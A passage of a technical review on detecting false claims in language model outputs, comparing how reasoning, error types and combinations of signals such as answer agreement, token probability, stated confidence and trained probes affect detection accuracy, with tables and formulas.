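Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results without reasoning and with it:

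| Model and question set (multiple-choice only) | Accuracy | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 91% → 98% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90% → 95% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 81% → 92% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67% → 88% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
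| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 55% → 77% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

The relative drops in AUROC are between 5% and 11%, closer to the medians in SALT's appendix than to its headline figure.

Some of the drop could again come from harder errors, because reasoning corrects many mistakes and may correct the easily detected ones first. But reasoning also raises the model's confidence in its remaining mistakes. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, both with and without reasoning. A detector rates the answer as very likely to be wrong without reasoning, but gives it only an average score with reasoning. Comparing detector scores with and without reasoning on all the questions a model gets wrong both times would show how much of the drop comes from this added confidence.

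Müller and colleagues found strong polarization in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but less in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, whose reasoning seemed to cover several options before reaching an answer. Stated confidence was also more informative in gpt-oss than in ordinary tuned models on some difficult questions. Cheng and colleagues' DeepSeek model doesn't fit this pattern well, since with reasoning it was more confident than Llama despite making more mistakes. It is smaller than Müller and colleagues' DeepSeek models, with 8 billion parameters compared with their 32 and 70 billion.

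### From calculations to facts

Reasoning may improve accuracy less on factual questions than on tasks like matrix multiplication, because working step by step can't supply a birthplace the model never learned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models on short factual questions, including those in SimpleQA and TriviaQA. If reasoning doesn't make a model more accurate on biographies, SALT's results give no reason to expect better calibration on them, and ranking could still get worse.

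Asking an ordinary model to reason is less risky for accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the reference from 30% to 35% on PopQA and from 79% to 82% on TriviaQA. The survey's finding concerns models trained to reason, which may differ from other models in ways besides their use of intermediate steps.

Reasoning changed the ranking of the signals on these short factual answers and on summaries. Methods that compare repeated answers held up better than those based on internal states or self-evaluation, and some of the more complex methods lost their usual advantage over perplexity. If this pattern holds for claims in long answers, reasoning should increase the lead of agreement between repeated answers over token probabilities and stated confidence.

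The results are less informative about probes, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out detectors that need training. The internal-state methods they tested include perplexity and formulas applied to activations. A trained probe might learn to recognize a mistaken conclusion that the model now gives a high probability, but it might also fail if its training examples came from answers written without reasoning.

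Checking the reasoning itself is even harder. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven methods on long chains of reasoning. Those based on internal signals had AUROCs below 0.53. One caught 92% of the hallucinations, but with an AUROC that low it must also have flagged most of the correct material. Methods that compare outputs struggled too, and computing semantic entropy for a text of about 1,000 tokens could take two hours. Agreement between outputs may therefore help in checking a reasoning model's final claims but not the steps that led to them.

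Qwen3-30B is available in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. To isolate the effect of reasoning training at a fixed size, researchers could have the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions write biographies of the same people, then score the claims with all four signals.

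## Which false claims each signal misses, and whether combining helps

Two signals with the same AUROC can miss different false claims. Using both may then catch errors that one alone would miss. If they miss the same claims, the second signal takes extra work and adds little.

### Errors that vary and errors that recur

Suppose that Marta Velling's biography contains two false claims. The model made up her 1970 prize, so it gave "1970" a low probability, and its fresh answers give other years or omit the prize. It also wrote that she studied in Copenhagen, because it has learned to link Danish botanists with that city. It gave "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.98, and all ten fresh answers repeat the claim. Agreement and token probability both catch the false claim about the prize but miss the one about Copenhagen. Stated confidence may miss the Copenhagen claim too.

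*DECK* sorts errors in short answers by these two properties, and its name comes from the initials of the four groups:

| | Answer changes between samples | Same answer in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: agreement catches it | Entrenched: both signals miss it |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: both signals catch it | Knotted: token confidence catches it |

Each axis uses the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The name "token confidence" is slightly misleading, because in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set it is P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

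The paper's worked example gives enough detail to count each kind of error. Llama-3-8B got 205 of 500 TriviaQA questions wrong. Of these errors, 119 (58%) were confabulations, 35 (17%) entrenched, 28 (14%) knotted and 23 (11%) drift. Agreement and P(True) together therefore flag 83% of the errors, more than either does alone. But a rule that flags an answer when either signal is low also flags more right answers:

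| Rule (short answers) | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is low | 69% | 20% |
| P(True) is low | 72% | 22% |
| Either is low | 83% | 32% |
| Both are low | 58% | 10% |

The "either" rule catches 14 percentage points more errors than agreement alone, but it also raises 12 points more false alarms. Most of the apparent gain comes from flagging more answers. Averaging the scores could work better than combining yes-or-no flags, because a flag doesn't record how low the score was.

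Entrenched errors may be more common in stronger models. On TriviaQA, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 for GPT-4o. The evidence that they are more common for famous subjects is limited. *DECK* puts 53% to 87% of answers about popular subjects in the entrenched group, but that group includes right answers that the model repeats confidently as well as repeated mistakes. GPT-4o answered 70% of the PopQA questions correctly, so many of its "entrenched" answers were probably true.

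### Which signals catch the repeated errors?

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as repeated only when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 resampled answers all match it in meaning. Checking whether the answers agree therefore can't detect these errors.

Token probability seldom helps either. A model that gave an answer a probability of 0.7 would produce it 15 times in a row less than 1% of the time, so an answer this stable usually has a probability close to 1. Its token probability can be lower if the model splits the probability among several phrasings of the same answer, which is one way a knotted error can arise.

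Some confident errors come from the prompt rather than from a false belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected short questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked. They then put an irrelevant introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the questions the model now got wrong. Depending on the model and the certainty measure, 10% to 40% of these wrong answers scored above the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

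The same questions produced confident errors under two different introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both, compared with about 4% for random subsets of the model's errors. When the researchers tested several signals for deciding which answers to withhold, resampling missed more of the errors than token probability did.

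Simhi and colleagues studied only questions whose answers the models knew, and deliberately left out learned misconceptions like the one about Copenhagen, so their range of 10% to 40% isn't the share of all errors that are confident. But their result suggests that asking the question again in plain words could fix the errors they did study. In a long answer, asking again about a claim on its own would do this, by removing earlier text that may have misled the model much as the child's introduction did.

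*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under every phrasing. (It calls the recurring kind "confabulation", the opposite of *DECK*'s usage.) Re-asking can expose an error only if some phrasing produces a different answer.

Of the four signals, only a probe might still catch errors that persist after rephrasing, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The detectors Cheang and colleagues tested scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from learned associations.

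*DECK* also tested signals on 500 questions with no known answer. The three models answered anyway 88% to 93% of the time, and nearly all the signals based on their output performed close to chance or worse. GPT-4o's P(True) scored 0.33, so it tended to be higher for invented answers than for admissions of ignorance. A probe on Llama-3-8B, trained on TriviaQA answers, scored 0.43 at the last layer and 0.63 at layer 8 of 32. This suggests that activations in some earlier layers contain a little information that the output lacks.

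The test is weaker evidence about repeated errors than the paper suggests, though. For GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, it sorted answers by word-for-word agreement. Every answer got the same value, so the test couldn't show whether those two models repeated their inventions. The grader also looked for set phrases such as "I don't know", so it may have marked some suitably cautious answers as inventions.

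For entrenched errors, *DECK* recommends using a different language model as a judge, since it may not make the same errors. The judge adds outside knowledge, so its score isn't a signal from the model that wrote the answer. Judging also works best when the judge has more knowledge than that model. GPT-4o scored 0.84 when judging Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, but the best judge of GPT-4o's answers scored 0.65, slightly below GPT-4o's P(True) at 0.68.

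### When a second signal adds information

Suppose that two signals each have an AUROC of A, and that their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for true and false claims. Averaging the signals keeps the gap between the typical true claim and the typical false claim. It also reduces the random scatter around that gap, because one signal may overrate a claim that the other underrates. The size of the reduction depends on ρ, the correlation between the signals among claims with the same truth label:

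AUROC of the average = Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) · √(2 / (1 + ρ)) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For A = 0.80, Φ⁻¹(A) is 0.84. If the signals' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the square root is 1.41, so the product is 1.19 and the AUROC is 0.88. If ρ is 0.8, the square root is 1.05 and the AUROC is 0.81.

When one signal is weaker, the weights matter too. With z₁ and z₂ for the two values of Φ⁻¹(AUROC), the best possible weights give

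z² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and the AUROC is Φ(z). The table shows what happens when a second signal joins one with an AUROC of 0.80:

| AUROC of second signal | Correlation | Plain average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that a plain average can be worse than the better signal alone. Even the best weighted average is no better than that signal there, because the weaker signal adds almost no new information.

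Entrenched errors also limit how well any combination can perform. If a fifth of false claims get the same scores as true claims on both signals, a combination can rank them against true claims no better than chance. Even if it ranked every other false claim perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90.

### Adding stated confidence to agreement

Jiang and colleagues tried the simplest combination on claims from long answers. They added each claim's post-hoc stated confidence to the share of answers that supported it. The table shows AUROC, along with the score for closeness, their measure of a claim's place in the network of answers:

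| Prompts and model | Agreement, 5 answers | With stated confidence | Agreement, 10 answers | With stated confidence | Closeness, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| Biographies, GPT-4 | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.843 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| PopQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.758 | 0.778 | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
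| PopQA, GPT-4 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 | 0.735 | 0.761 | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.772 |

With ten answers, adding stated confidence to the agreement score helps for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 but slightly hurts for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly by separating claims that have the same agreement score. The results for closeness support this, since closeness also breaks ties but doesn't use stated confidence. With only five answers, closeness beats the ten-answer combination of agreement and stated confidence in four of the six rows and comes within 0.003 of it in the other two.

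Besides breaking ties, a simple sum can reverse the order of claims whose agreement scores differ. A claim with agreement of 0.9 and stated confidence of 0.4 totals 1.3, so it ranks below a claim with agreement of 0.6 and stated confidence of 0.8, which totals 1.4. If stated confidence is the less reliable signal, such reversals will often be mistakes, which could explain GPT-4's losses. Adding only a hundredth of the stated confidence would break ties without reversing any other pair. Comparing that score with the full sum would show how much stated confidence adds beyond breaking ties.

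### Better weights, and a penalty for disagreement

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, found larger gains. They combined agreement with a confidence rating from 0 to 10 for each claim, using a separate set of examples to choose the weights. GPT-4o labelled the claims with evidence from Wikipedia and Google. The AUROC scores for Llama-3-8B were:

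| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Stated rating | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Lower of the two | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Weighted average | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average with shifting weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The best combination beats agreement by 0.02 on biographies, 0.03 on LongFact and 0.06 on WildHallucinations. The gain is largest where the two signals are about equally good, as the formula predicts. If the scores were normally distributed and the weights were optimal, the weighted averages would imply correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.25 between the two signals.

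In the researchers' own measurements, agreement correlated only weakly with several forms of self-assessment at the level of claims. The forms of self-assessment correlated more strongly with one another, so combining two of them, the stated rating and P(True), didn't improve calibration.

The shifting weights respond to disagreement between the signals. With A and B for the two scores and α for the usual weight on A, the method computes

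α′ = α + γ(B − A), then combined score = α′A + (1 − α′)B

where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. Multiplying this out gives the ordinary weighted average minus γ(B − A)². The method is thus a penalty on disagreement. If both signals give a claim 0.6, its score stays at 0.6. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, equal weights again give an average of 0.6, but the penalty lowers it to 0.564.

The penalty improves the ranking score by only about 0.01, so most of the benefit comes from using two different signals. Calibration improves more than ranking does. On biographies, the expected calibration error fell from 0.10 for agreement alone to 0.04 for the penalized average. On LongFact, the stated rating alone was as well calibrated as the combination.

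*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also reports some of the clearest exceptions to agreement's lead over untrained self-assessment. For Llama-3-70B, the stated rating scored 0.81 on WildHallucinations and agreement scored 0.78, while the two were about equal on LongFact. Qwen2-72B showed nearly the same pattern. On biographies, agreement still led by 0.09 for Llama-3-70B and 0.12 for Qwen2-72B. Combining signals might help these larger models most outside biographies, but the main results for combined scores cover only Llama-3-8B.

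These gains may be near the high end of what combining signals can achieve. On biographies, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's average of agreement and corrected confidence scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than agreement alone. Some of the gain on Llama-3-8B could also come from breaking ties between claims, since Zhang and colleagues' agreement score was again a count of yes-or-no verdicts.

### Nineteen methods on short answers

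Bakman and colleagues combined 19 methods, but only on short answers to TriviaQA questions and on GSM8K mathematics problems. The methods produce scores on very different scales, so a raw average is almost meaningless. For example, if a true claim has agreement of 0.9 and a summed log-probability of −6, and a false claim has 0.3 and −4, the raw averages are −2.55 and −1.85. The false claim ranks higher only because the log-probabilities are larger in magnitude than the agreement scores.

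Standardizing the scores solves this:

standardized score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Bakman and colleagues estimated each method's mean and standard deviation from 100 examples. If agreement has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the true claim scores 1.5 and the false one scores −1.5. If the log-probability has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3, the true claim scores −0.33 and the false one scores 0.33. The two scores now average 0.58 for the true claim and −0.58 for the false one.

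This step needs no truth labels. The researchers also tried calibrating each score with isotonic regression and training a linear model to weight the methods, both of which used the labels of the 100 examples. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

| Method (short answers only) | TriviaQA: Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA: GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K: Llama-3-8B | GSM8K: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
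| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of standardized scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Best single untrained method | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average of standardized scores, untrained methods | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The largest gain over the best single method is 0.06, for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, which would be very roughly 0.03 in AUROC. On mathematics, averaging the standardized scores does worse than the best single method for both models, probably because weighting every method equally gives the weak ones too much influence. The linear model avoids this and never does worse than the best single method. A decision tree trained on the same 100 examples scored only 0.43 to 0.47, so a more flexible way of combining scores isn't necessarily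 better.

Two of the 19 methods, SAPLMA and LARS, were trained on thousands of labelled examples, including TriviaQA and GSM8K questions. SAPLMA is a probe that the researchers could run only on Llama-3-8B. LARS is a small network that takes the question, the answer and the answer's token probabilities as input. In three of the four columns, the better of these trained methods beat every combination of the untrained ones. On Llama-3-8B's mathematics answers, it scored 0.72, while the best combination of untrained methods scored 0.61.

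*DECK* reports larger gains, also on short answers, but all its combinations include a judge from a list that contains models other than the one that wrote the answers. Adding signals to the best judge raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers and from 0.79 to 0.86 on GPT-4o's PopQA answers. The judge isn't always the best single method. On GPT-4o's TriviaQA answers, P(True) alone scored 0.68 on the full set, while the best combination scored 0.64 on the half of the data kept for testing.

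### More samples, another signal or a probe

Someone who has text but no labels can either collect more answers or add the model's stated confidence to the answers they have. In Jiang and colleagues' results, ten answers alone beat five answers plus stated confidence in four of the six rows. But for an answer with 25 claims, five more answers take five full generations and 125 more checks, while asking for confidence takes 25 short queries. Adding stated confidence is therefore sensible when computation is limited.

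Adding stated confidence may be an even better use of resources with Bouchard and colleagues' averaged entailment probabilities, which gain little from more than five answers. But these probabilities rarely tie, so stated confidence would have to add information, not just break ties. The weak correlations Zhang and colleagues found suggest it can, at least outside biographies. Their gains of 0.02 to 0.06 are probably larger than we should expect here, because their version of agreement leaves more room for improvement.

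If you have access to the model's activations and a few thousand labelled answers, adding a trained probe is likely to help more than adding another untrained signal. Bakman and colleagues' results suggest this for short answers, and on long answers Obeso and colleagues' probes far outperformed token probabilities.

Adding agreement to a probe could then help a little more. With AUROCs of 0.87 for the probe and 0.77 for agreement, the formula gives 0.91 with the best weights if the two are independent and 0.89 if they correlate at 0.3. The gain disappears at a correlation of about 0.66. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included probes, and Bakman and colleagues combined one with other methods only on short answers, so their results can't show which correlation is realistic for claims. Measuring the correlation separately among false claims would be especially useful,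 because a high correlation there would mean that the probe and agreement miss the same errors.
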